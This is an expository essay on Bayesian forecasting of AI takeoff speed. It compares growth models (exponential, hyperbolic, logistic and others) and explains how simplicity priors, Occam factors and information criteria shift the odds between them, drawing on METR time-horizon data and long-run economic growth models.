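# Simplicity priors over growth models in Bayesian forecasts of AI takeoff speed

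## What are forecasters choosing between when they choose a growth model?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at that research to far beyond it. Forecasting takeoff speed requires a growth model, which is an equation or curve for how a quantity, here AI capability or economic output, changes over time. Several growth models can fit the same past data and then diverge, so that one reaches a given level in a few years while another takes decades or never reaches it. The forecaster therefore also has to judge how probable each model is. The prior over models is the probability assigned to each one before considering the data. A simplicity prior gives more probability to models with fewer parameters or a shorter description.

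### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers have used the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the usage so inconsistent that they use a narrower concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

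The process has begun in Ord's broad sense. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Even an exact doubling would fit more than one growth model. It could be a single step from one steady rate to another, or the start of an acceleration that feeds on itself.

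How fast takeoff goes is a separate question from when it starts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings moved him strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards.

Researchers measure takeoff speed in different ways. Davidson's 2023 measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he assumed that AI reaches the 100% level by 2100 and gave about 10% to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten. When he counted only tasks in AI research, his probability for a takeoff of under a year fell from 25% to 10%. Both figures reflect the same views about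 AI progress. He expected AI to automate AI research ahead of the rest of the economy, so the economy-wide measure starts when the automation of AI research is already well under way.

Another common measure of takeoff speed uses economic growth, and counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output can lag behind AI capabilities because firms have to deploy the systems, so Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

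### The candidate growth models

A is the quantity of interest, and dA/dt is its rate of change per year. The six models below all start at A = 1 and initially grow by 0.1 a year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Growth model | Equation | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = 0.1A | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
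| Superexponential without a singularity | dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + ln A) | 1.11 | 1.91 | 4.30 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = 0.1A² | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 | no value (infinite at year 10) |
| Logistic, with a ceiling at 10 | dA/dt = 0.111A(1 − A/10) | 1.10 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 5.06 |
| Two exponential phases | dA/dt = 0.1A to year 5, then 0.3A | 1.11 | 1.65 | 5.47 | 148 |

After one year, a forecaster would need measurements accurate to better than 1% to tell any of these models apart. By year 20, the linear model has tripled and the superexponential one has grown almost 600-fold, while the hyperbolic one already reached infinity at year 10.

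Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, here just under seven years. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and it may or may not reach infinity at a finite date. The version in the table that stays finite is doubly exponential, which is closely related to an equation Ord studies, dA/dt = A log A. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known case. Ord is not sure that anyone working on singular models believes growth would actually become infinite. Proponents claim that the curve fits a substantial part of the growth, until some limit missing from the equation takes effect.

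Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the early part of the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its own data, because with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

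A forecaster can also choose a model in which one exponential follows another. Ord finds a sequence of this kind plausible for AI. In it, human researchers drive the first exponential, then AI shortens the research cycle and the growth rate rises. Once the cycle reaches a minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now much faster and at machine speed, and finally capability levels off. An observer during the period of rising growth rates would see superexponential growth and would be right to model it that way for a time.

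### How the growth exponent sets the doubling times

One equation covers much of this range:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p sets the shape, because it fixes how much faster A grows once A is larger. (Ord writes r for it.) Take any p other than 1. The time A needs to double from its current level is then

A^(1−p) × (2^(1−p) − 1) / (k(1−p)).

The next doubling starts from 2A instead of A, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long, and each later doubling differs from the one before it by the same factor. When p is below 1, the factor is above 1 and doublings get slower. When p = 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

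Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With p = 0, which is linear growth, the next three take two, four and eight years. With p = 2, they take six months, three months and six weeks, and infinitely many doublings occur within two years. Ord retells a similar example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the researchers' speed and so halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after four years.

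Values of p close to 1 deserve more attention than these because small differences there have large effects. Twenty doublings multiply A by about a million. If the first takes a year, all twenty take 42 years at p = 0.9, 20 years at p = 1 and 11 years at p = 1.1. At p = 1.1, A becomes infinite just before year 15. After only the first two or three doublings, a forecaster would have a hard time telling 0.9 from 1.1.

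Cunningham and colleagues derive the same three regimes for a more general equation that replaces the constant p with an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%. This elasticity can change as the technology advances, so a self-sustaining acceleration can later stop, for instance because experiments run short of computing power.

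### METR's time horizon

Much of the data in this debate comes from a single measure, the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR times human experts on a suite of mostly software tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length where that curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works on them, and an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks that take a person two hours several times faster than the person would.

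METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is a step of the same height. If growth is exponential, every doubling also takes the same time, so the points form a straight line. The line bends upward if doubling times shrink and downward if they lengthen. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR's method does not force the line to be straight, because the release dates of the AI models play no part in estimating their horizons.

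It is hard to tell whether the line is straight. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The doubling time was therefore about 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1 and about 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, which looks like a bend. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the later doubling time anywhere from 4.8 months down to 2.1. Three points are also too few to distinguish a continuing acceleration from a single switch to a faster exponential. METR updated its plot in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a horizon of about one working week for the best models and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

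The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, progress by chess programs is roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponential in the odds of winning, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Time horizons raise a similar worry. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A straight line on METR's plot therefore describes task lengths, and it need not mean that AI overcomes equal amounts of difficulty in equal times. Switching to a logarithmic scale can remove a bend in a trend but not a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

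### Weighing the models with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way of combining prior opinion with data, and it applies to whole models as well as to single numbers. For two growth models M1 and M2 and data D,

P(M1 | D) / P(M2 | D) = [P(M1) / P(M2)] × [P(D | M1) / P(D | M2)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the marginal likelihoods. A marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior on the model's parameters. (The averaging carries its own penalty for flexible models, the Occam factor.)

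A forecaster who starts with 80% on exponential growth and 20% on an accelerating model has prior odds of 4 to 1 in favor of exponential growth. If the data are four times as probable under the accelerating model, the posterior odds are 1 to 1. If the data are equally probable under both models, the forecaster stays at 80% and 20%, and a colleague who started at 50% on each stays there too. Sharing more data of this kind would not bring their probabilities closer together.

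Their forecasts are then mixtures. The probability of an event is its probability under each model, multiplied by that model's posterior weight and summed over the models. Suppose the best horizon today is 40 hours and the next doubling will take four months. Six doublings lead to 2,560 hours, somewhat more than a year of full-time work. With a constant doubling time, this takes 24 months. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before (which corresponds to a p of about 1.3), it takes under 15 months, and the modeled horizon becomes infinite by month 20. If the models are treated as exact, the chance of a 2,560-hour horizon within 18 months is 100% under the accelerating model and zero under the exponential one. The two forecasters' answers are therefore 20% and 50%, the same as their priors on the accelerating model.

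A single forecast date hides the difference between the two models. With weights of 80% and 20%, the weighted average of their arrival times is about month 22, but neither model predicts that the horizon will cross the threshold then.

New data will eventually distinguish the two models, though perhaps not soon enough to be useful. After a year, the exponential model puts the horizon at 320 hours and the accelerating model at about 690. These forecasts differ by a factor of about two, much less than the factor of thirteen spanned by METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

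In a takeoff forecast, a forecaster can put a prior on the shape of a trend, on a parameter within an equation already accepted, or on the equation itself. The example above was of the first kind, with probability divided between a straight and a bending line. For the second kind, Chan and colleagues discuss the returns parameter r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Progress can accelerate without more hardware only if r is above 1, so the forecast chance of an explosion depends largely on how much probability the forecaster puts above that value. The third kind matters for equations such as dA/dt = kA^p, where growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, a case economists call a knife-edge. A forecaster who spreads belief smoothly over p gives that case zero probability, which leaves only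 growth that eventually falls behind every exponential and growth that ends in a singularity. Ord objects that this result comes mostly from assuming a power law. If the forecaster allows for other forms, such as A log A, some probability also goes to growth that outruns every exponential without ever reaching infinity.

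## What makes one growth model simpler than another, and how does Bayes' rule reward it?

Since no data can raise a probability of zero, a forecaster who wants to allow for exponential growth has to give the growth exponent p = 1 its own probability, say 30%, and spread the other 70% over the other values of p. People often defend this by saying that exponential growth is the simpler law. But Bayes' rule can also favour the simpler of two models that start with equal probability, because a flexible model often has a lower marginal likelihood. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) links both effects to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The two effects enter at different steps of the calculation and multiply, so it is easy to penalise a complicated model twice.

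### Giving a law its own probability

In papers they wrote between 1919 and 1923, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed reserving some probability for an exact law. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea to a puzzle from the philosopher C. D. Broad. Suppose an unknown number of a million apple trees bear apples, and every number from zero to a million is equally probable. Someone checks 1,000 trees and finds apples on all of them. The probability that all million bear apples is still only 1,001 in 1,000,001, or about 0.1%. Wrinch and Jeffreys thought this absurd, and gave the general law a starting probability that does not depend on the number of trees. In a version that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1932, a law that starts at 10% reaches 99% after 1,000 cases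 without an exception.

A prior probability can come from background knowledge instead of simplicity, as in Haldane's example of a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. If two of its genes lie on different chromosomes, each offspring has a probability of exactly one half of showing a new combination of the two traits. Two genes picked at random have an 11/12 chance of lying on different chromosomes, so Haldane assigned a prior probability of 11/12 to the value being exactly one half. After 160 of 400 offspring showed new combinations, that probability fell to 2.8%.

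Forecasters of AI progress have nothing like a chromosome count. Wrinch and Jeffreys faced the same difficulty with scientific laws in general and answered it with their simplicity postulate, that simpler laws have greater prior probability. According to *Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffreys later quantified this by writing each law as a differential equation and adding up its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. A law with total m has prior probability 2^(−m).

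This works imperfectly on growth models because m depends on the definition of "degree" and the choice of units. The exponential law dA/dt = A has order 1, degree 1 and two coefficients of 1, so m = 4. The hyperbolic law dA/dt = A² also has m = 4 if "degree" has its textbook meaning, the power of the highest derivative. If it means the power of A, m = 5 and hyperbolic growth is half as probable. Units matter because Jeffreys wanted whole-number coefficients, so dA/dt = 0.1A has to become 10 dA/dt = A, with m = 13. Measuring time in decades instead of years turns the same law into dA/dt = A, which is 512 times as probable.

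According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008), Jeffreys suggested either 2^(−m) or 6/(π²m²) only because both series have a finite sum, and he himself pointed out that m is hard to define. A law with m = 10 is 512 times less probable than one with m = 1 under the first formula, but 100 times less probable under the second. In *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015), Robert wrote that prior opinions about models are "at best qualitative and at worst missing". Forecasters face this problem when they try to decide whether exponential growth deserves odds of 2 to 1 or 10 to 1.

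The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more basic objection, that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero. "The trend is a parabola" therefore cannot be less probable than "the trend is a straight line", whatever the simplicity postulate implies. The usual reply is to exclude straight lines from the parabola family by requiring a nonzero coefficient. A forecaster can then consistently think "no bend" more probable than "some bend".

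Ray Solomonoff, whose researchers running on their own computers illustrated singular growth, replaced equations with computer programs in the 1960s. His prior gives a sequence of data x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over every program q whose output begins with x, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. To predict the next observation, one divides M of the data with that observation added by M of the data alone. This handles any hypothesis that a computer can run, including growth curves nobody has thought of. The drawback is that M is uncomputable. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can come ever closer to it, but in practice a forecaster who invokes Solomonoff is guessing how many bits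 each growth model would take.

### The Occam factor

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argued that Bayes' rule can favour simple models even when the prior does not. If a forecaster gives a simple and a complex model equal prior probability and both fit the data, the data will usually favour the simple one. Each model's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to 1, so a flexible model that can fit many data sets assigns less probability to each of them.

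MacKay used the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One explanation is "add 4 each time". Another is a cubic formula that fits the four numbers equally well and continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. To compute marginal likelihoods, he let the first number and the added number each be any integer from −50 to 50, so the observed sequence had a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the family "add n". The cubic family has three fractions that must take the right values, and under a similar prior the sequence had a probability of 2.5 in a trillion. Even with equal prior probabilities for the two families, the odds are about forty million to one for "add n".

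For a model with one free parameter, he approximates the calculation as

marginal likelihood ≈ likelihood at the best fit × Occam factor.

If the prior on the parameter is flat, the Occam factor is the width of the range that fits the data divided by the width of the range that the prior allowed. If a model fits the data in only one eighth of its prior range, its Occam factor is about 1/8. Complexity in this sense depends on more than the number of parameters. MacKay compares three models with one parameter each and calls the one with the widest prior range the most complex. The simplest model doesn't always score highest, and in his example it fits so badly that the middle one does.

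Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, contains an early form of this argument. One hypothesis puts a measurement within ±ε of some value, and another allows a much wider range of ±E. If the measurement falls in the narrow range, the odds on the more precise hypothesis rise by a factor of about E/ε.

### A straight line against a curve

To compare two models of a capability trend, let y be the base-2 logarithm of capability, so that an increase of 1 is one doubling, and let t be time in years. Exponential growth is a straight line, y = a + bt. The alternative is a curve with one more parameter, y = a + bt + ct². If capability starts out doubling three times a year (b = 3), setting c = 0.2 raises the rate to 3.4 doublings a year after one year and 5 after five years. By then capability has doubled 15 times on the line and 20 times on the curve, a 32-fold difference.

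Suppose that the data put c at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the uncertainty has a normal distribution. The straight line is the special case c = 0, which permits a shortcut called the Savage–Dickey density ratio. Trotta (2008), in *Applications of Bayesian model selection to cosmological parameters*, gives it as

odds for the line = posterior density at c = 0 / prior density at c = 0,

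with both densities taken from the model that has the extra parameter. If c = 0 is more credible after the data than before, the line gains. The priors on a and b have to be the same in both models once c is zero, a condition that *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors* (2022) spells out. That paper also shows that an estimate and its standard error are enough to approximate the odds.

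Zero lies two standard deviations from the estimate, so the posterior density there is

(1 / (0.1 × √(2π))) × e^(−2) = 3.99 × 0.135 = 0.54.

A uniform prior on c from −1 to 1 has a density of 1/2, so the odds for the line are 0.54/0.5, or 1.08 to 1. Widening the prior to run from −10 to 10 lowers the density to 1/20 and raises the odds to 0.54/0.05, or 10.8 to 1.

| Prior on c | Odds from the data | Probability of the line, starting at 50% | Probability of the line, starting at 80% |
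|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 for the curve | 36% | 69% |
| Uniform, −1 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 for the line | 52% | 81% |
| Uniform, −10 to 10 | 10.8 to 1 for the line | 92% | 98% |

The data and the fit are the same in every row, and only the Occam factor changes. At its best value, c = 0.2, the curve makes the data 7.4 times as probable as the line does. The data leave an effective range of about 0.25 for c, which is one eighth of the range from −1 to 1 and one eightieth of the range from −10 to 10. Dividing 7.4 by 8 gives nearly even odds, and dividing it by 80 gives odds of about 11 to 1 against the curve. Under the wide prior, nine tenths of the curve's probability was on values beyond ±1, which the data rule out. Two forecasters with these priors would agree that c is about 0.2 if there is a bend, but disagree about how likely a bend is.

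A wide prior is a strong assumption. Someone who lets c range from −10 to 10 to express ignorance is in effect assuming that any bend is probably sharp. With three doublings a year at the start, c = −10 means that capability falls to 1/128 of its initial level within a year, and c = 10 means that it grows more than 8,000-fold. Default ranges can have the same effect. If the forecaster measures time in months and again lets c run from −1 to 1, the range in yearly units is −144 to 144, and the odds for the line become about 155 to 1. The top row of the table is for someone who has already ruled out a slowdown, and that opinion alone turns a near tie into odds of almost 2 to 1 for acceleration.

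The last column combines the Occam factor with an explicit preference for exponential growth. A forecaster who starts at 4 to 1 for exponential growth because it is simpler, and also picks a wide prior on c, ends up at 43 to 1. Together, these choices leave acceleration with a probability of about 2%, though each may feel like caution about unusual curves.

A conventional significance test rejects the straight line, because an estimate two standard deviations from zero is just significant at the 5% level, but the wide prior gives odds of nearly 11 to 1 in the line's favour. Statisticians call this kind of conflict Lindley's paradox. The significance test overstates the case for the curve here, because even a prior that put c at exactly 0.2 in advance would give the curve odds of only 7.4 to 1.

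Better data could lead both forecasters to favour the same model, but they would still disagree about the odds. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.2 and the standard deviation halves to 0.05. The odds are then 187 to 1 for the curve under the narrow prior and 19 to 1 under the wide one. If the estimate instead moves to zero, with the standard deviation still at 0.05, the odds for the line are 16 to 1 under the narrow prior and 160 to 1 under the wide one. Trotta explains that evidence against the simpler model grows with the square of the number of standard deviations between the estimate and the model's prediction, while evidence for it grows only with the logarithm of the precision. When the measurement agrees with the simple model, he says, the odds in that model's favour depend on the choice of prior.

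MacKay held that the details of the priors do not change the qualitative effect, and that they matter less as problems get larger. This is true for his number sequence, where the odds are forty million to one and a factor of ten makes little difference. When a capability trend bends only slightly, the odds between growth models are much closer, and a factor of ten decides which model is favored.

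Physicists can sometimes get a prior's width from theory. Trotta tested whether the scalar spectral index, a number describing the early universe, is exactly 1. A standard version of inflation theory confines it to roughly 0.8 to 1.2, so he used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 and found odds of about 17 to 1 against the exact value. A flat prior over that range gave nearly the same result. Forecasters have no comparable theory to limit how sharply AI progress could bend. The best substitute is to report how the odds change over a range of priors, as *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) recommends. A forecaster might report, for example, that they run from 2 to 1 for the curve to 11 to 1 for the line.

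### Practical scores

Analysts often use a ready-made score instead of specifying a prior on the parameters. Some of these scores estimate how probable a model is, but others measure how well it predicts.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) takes the logarithm of the likelihood at the best fit and subtracts (d/2) × ln n, where d is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of data points. (Many programs multiply this by −2, so that lower is better.) In the example, the curve gains 2 for its better fit and loses half of ln n for its extra parameter. With the estimate and its error as given, BIC favours the curve if there are fewer than 55 data points and the line if there are more. In large samples, the difference between two BIC values approximates the logarithm of the ratio of marginal likelihoods, so together with prior odds it gives rough model probabilities. This approximation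 assumes a prior that carries about as much information as one data point, so using BIC fixes the prior's width. With 20 data points, the prior on c has a standard deviation of about 0.45.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 for each parameter regardless of the number of data points, so it favours the curve here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Malcolm Forster sees no real conflict between AIC and BIC if AIC is used to find models that predict accurately and BIC to find models that are probably true. So a difference in AIC does not measure how probable a model is.

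The leave-one-out expected log predictive density (ELPD-LOO) tests prediction more directly. The analyst removes one data point, fits the model to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the removed point. The score is the sum of these logarithms over all points. It includes no explicit penalty for complexity, but a model that fits noise in the data will predict the removed points badly and score lower.

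MacKay's chapter explains why the width of the prior on c hardly affects the leave-one-out score. The log marginal likelihood is also a sum of predictive scores, but the model has to predict the first point from its prior alone, the second from the first, and so on. A wide prior on c mainly worsens the early predictions. Leave-one-out predicts each point from all the others, which largely fix c. This makes the score more robust, but neither the score nor its exponential is a model probability. The score is also less suited to forecasting takeoff, which requires extrapolation, because most of the left-out points lie in the middle of the series, where a line and a gentle curve both interpolate well.

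Stacking uses the same leave-one-out predictions to combine models. It chooses nonnegative weights that add up to 1 so that the weighted mixture gives the left-out points the highest total score. These weights can be very different from the probabilities that the models are true. Suppose a line and a curve have no parameters left to fit. On 55 of 100 data points, the line gives the observation a density of 0.4 and the curve gives it 0.1, and on the other 45 the densities are reversed. Multiplying the densities gives odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, for the line, but stacking gives it a weight of only 58%. The odds are for the line being the true model, assuming that one of the two is, while the weight is the line's share in a mixture meant to predict similar data, even if both models are wrong. The stacking weight on an accelerating model is therefore not the probability of acceleration.

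Penalised complexity priors, which Daniel Simpson and colleagues proposed in *Penalising Model Component Complexity* (2017), work inside a single model. The analyst names a simple base model, here the straight line, and measures how far each value of c takes the curve away from it. The prior probability falls off exponentially with this distance. In this example, the prior on c is a peak at zero with exponential tails on both sides. The analyst sets its width by stating how much bend would be surprising, for instance "there is a 1% chance that c lies beyond ±1". Under that prior, the most probable value of c moves from 0.20 to about 0.15. This is a gentler simplicity prior, but it gives a perfectly straight line no probability of its own. A forecaster who wants to know how probable the line is still has to assign it a separate prior probability.

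### Reasons for favouring simple laws

The Occam factor follows from the rules of probability once the priors on the parameters are set, but any extra prior preference for simple models needs a separate justification.

One reason to favor simple growth models is that simple laws have done well in science. Physics has many examples, but the record is mixed. In the debate over how animal and plant species spread across the world, Darwin's side assumed fixed continents and occasional long journeys by sea. Its opponents proposed land bridges and, later, moving continents. Darwin's theory needed fewer kinds of things, but the continents do move. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a preference for simplicity is only as good as the background knowledge behind it in a given field. A trend in AI capability combines the effects of investment, hardware, algorithms and the choice of test, so the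 success of Newton's laws is weak evidence that it follows a simple equation. A record of how simple curves have performed on other technologies would be better evidence.

Probabilities add up to 1, so among infinitely many possible laws, at most ten can have a probability of 10% or more, and at most a hundred can have 1% or more. The probabilities must therefore eventually shrink towards zero along any infinite list of laws. If the list runs from short descriptions to long ones, sufficiently long descriptions must be improbable, because there are only finitely many short ones. This mathematical argument is sound, but it doesn't determine which of the first few laws are more probable. A prior could peak at moderately complicated laws and only then decline. Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth all have short equations, so the argument doesn't rank them, and a forecaster who considers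 six models can give each of them a probability of one sixth.

Avoiding overfitting is a more practical reason for a simplicity prior, but the marginal likelihood and the leave-one-out score already guard against it. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every data point, noise included, and then predict badly. Forecasters should guard against this, but also giving the flexible model a low prior probability penalizes it twice for the same fault. The overfitting argument also concerns models with many adjustable parameters, and the most alarming growth models have very few.

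### Simple in which language?

The length of a model's description depends on the language it is written in. A programming language with a built-in command for exponential growth makes that law short, and another language could do the same for hyperbolic growth. Solomonoff's defenders partly answer this problem by pointing out that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching languages changes description lengths by at most the length of the translator. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) concludes from this that Bayesian updating eventually overrides the choice of language.

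The choice of language may matter for a long time before the data outweigh it. A 20-bit translator can shift the odds between two laws by a factor of a million. Rathmanner and Hutter concede in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that for a short sequence one can pick a reference machine that predicts any continuation one likes. They suggest putting all relevant prior knowledge before the data, which makes the sequence long and the choice of machine less important. An AI forecaster would then have to encode the history of science and technology first, and the result would depend more on that history than on the brevity of equations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the two standard defences are incompatible. Defenders answer the language problem by appealing to long-run behaviour and the uncomputability problem by appealing to computable approximations,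 but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

Counting parameters does not depend on a choice of language, but it misses some differences between models. Exponential growth and hyperbolic growth with p fixed at 2 each have two parameters, a starting level and a rate, so they count as equally simple even though only hyperbolic growth has a singularity. A logistic curve has a third parameter for its ceiling, and a model with two exponential phases has four (a starting level, two rates and a switching date). The count therefore ranks hyperbolic growth as simpler than logistic growth, which levels off.

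Counting parameters also doesn't measure how flexible each one is. A sine wave with one adjustable frequency can fit any series of readings between −1 and 1 as closely as desired, if their dates are irregular enough. The parameter count also cannot explain why scientists prefer round numbers. Gregor Mendel found an average ratio of 2.98 to 1 in his pea experiments and concluded that the true ratio was 3 to 1, although both have the same number of free parameters. A forecaster who prefers p = 1 to p = 1.07 is making the same kind of choice, and needs to justify it by something other than a parameter count.

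A law that is simple in one variable may be complicated in another. The hyperbolic model dA/dt = 0.1A², starting at A = 1, becomes a straight line if we plot 1/A instead of the logarithm of A. The line, 1/A = 1 − 0.1t, reaches zero in year 10, while exponential growth becomes a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. The reciprocal is a natural variable to plot because, if an AI system fails at a constant rate per hour of task, its failure rate is 0.69 divided by its time horizon. A researcher who plotted failure rates and preferred straight lines would favour hyperbolic growth of the horizon, while one who plotted the logarithm of the horizon would favour exponential growth on the same data. The choice of variable also affects which law has the shorter differential equation. Leaving constants aside, exponential growth is shorter in terms of A, but in terms of the failure rate u,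 hyperbolic growth is du/dt = −1 and exponential growth is du/dt = −u, so hyperbolic growth is shorter.

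## Does economic history support a single law of accelerating growth?

World output has grown far faster since 1800 than in the ten thousand years before, and AI forecasters use this history to judge how surprising another large acceleration would be. If growth has always sped up as the economy got larger, a takeoff driven by AI would continue an old trend. If growth instead jumped two or three times, history gives less guidance about when growth will next speed up. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found very little evidence for the continuous trend. In the comments under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the trend, partly because it is the simpler model.

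### Three models of the long run

The economist Michael Kremer gave the continuous trend its best-known theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model has a fixed amount of land, so output is Y = AP^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1. Whenever technology improves, population grows until output per person is back at subsistence, which keeps A proportional to P^(1−α). More people also have more ideas, so A grows at a percentage rate proportional to P. Population then has to do the same, which gives

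dP/dt = kP².

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. Garfinkel notes that even if existing technology gave no help in finding new ideas, population's growth rate would be proportional to P^(2/3), which still produces a singularity. But he also found that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. As further evidence, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

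David Roodman, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy called *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a more flexible law to gross world product Y:

(dY/dt)/Y = aY^b + c.

Growth is exponential when b = 0, but if a is positive, any b above 0 makes output reach infinity in finite time. When c is small, b is approximately p − 1, where p is the growth exponent. Roodman's estimate of b since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, so p is about 1.55 and each doubling takes roughly a third less time than the last. He also added random shocks that feed back into growth, so a lucky century raises output and speeds up growth in the next. These shocks greatly affect when growth takes off. When Roodman restarted the fitted model in 10,000 BC, it took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs.

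Roodman's model projects infinite output at a median date of 2047. Without the shocks and the constant c, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(b × current growth rate). At 3% growth a year and b = 0.55, that is about 61 years, which puts the date in the late 2080s. For output to become infinite by 2047, it would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice its actual rate. The 2047 date therefore depends on the economy returning to a trend it has fallen behind. Christiano says that neither he nor Roodman trusts the model's dates.

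The economist Robin Hanson proposed the main alternative in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted two million years of estimated world product with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Each transition sped up growth more than a hundredfold. If the next speed-up is as large as either of these, the economy will double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson wrote that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century", though he called this only a weak suggestion from the data.

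| Model | Equation | Numbers to fit | Implied future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | dP/dt = kP² | 2 | Infinite growth rates in the early 21st century, if the trend had continued |
| Roodman | (dY/dt)/Y = aY^b + c, with random shocks | 5 | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 |
| Hanson | Three exponentials, combined | 6 or more | A new mode, perhaps within a century, with a doubling time of days or weeks |

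The parameter counts include the starting level. Each of the three exponentials needs a level and a rate, and Hanson's way of combining them needs further parameters for how sharply one mode gives way to the next. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in modes, growth during the rest of the current mode will probably be slower than continuous acceleration would predict, but a much faster mode could begin at some point.

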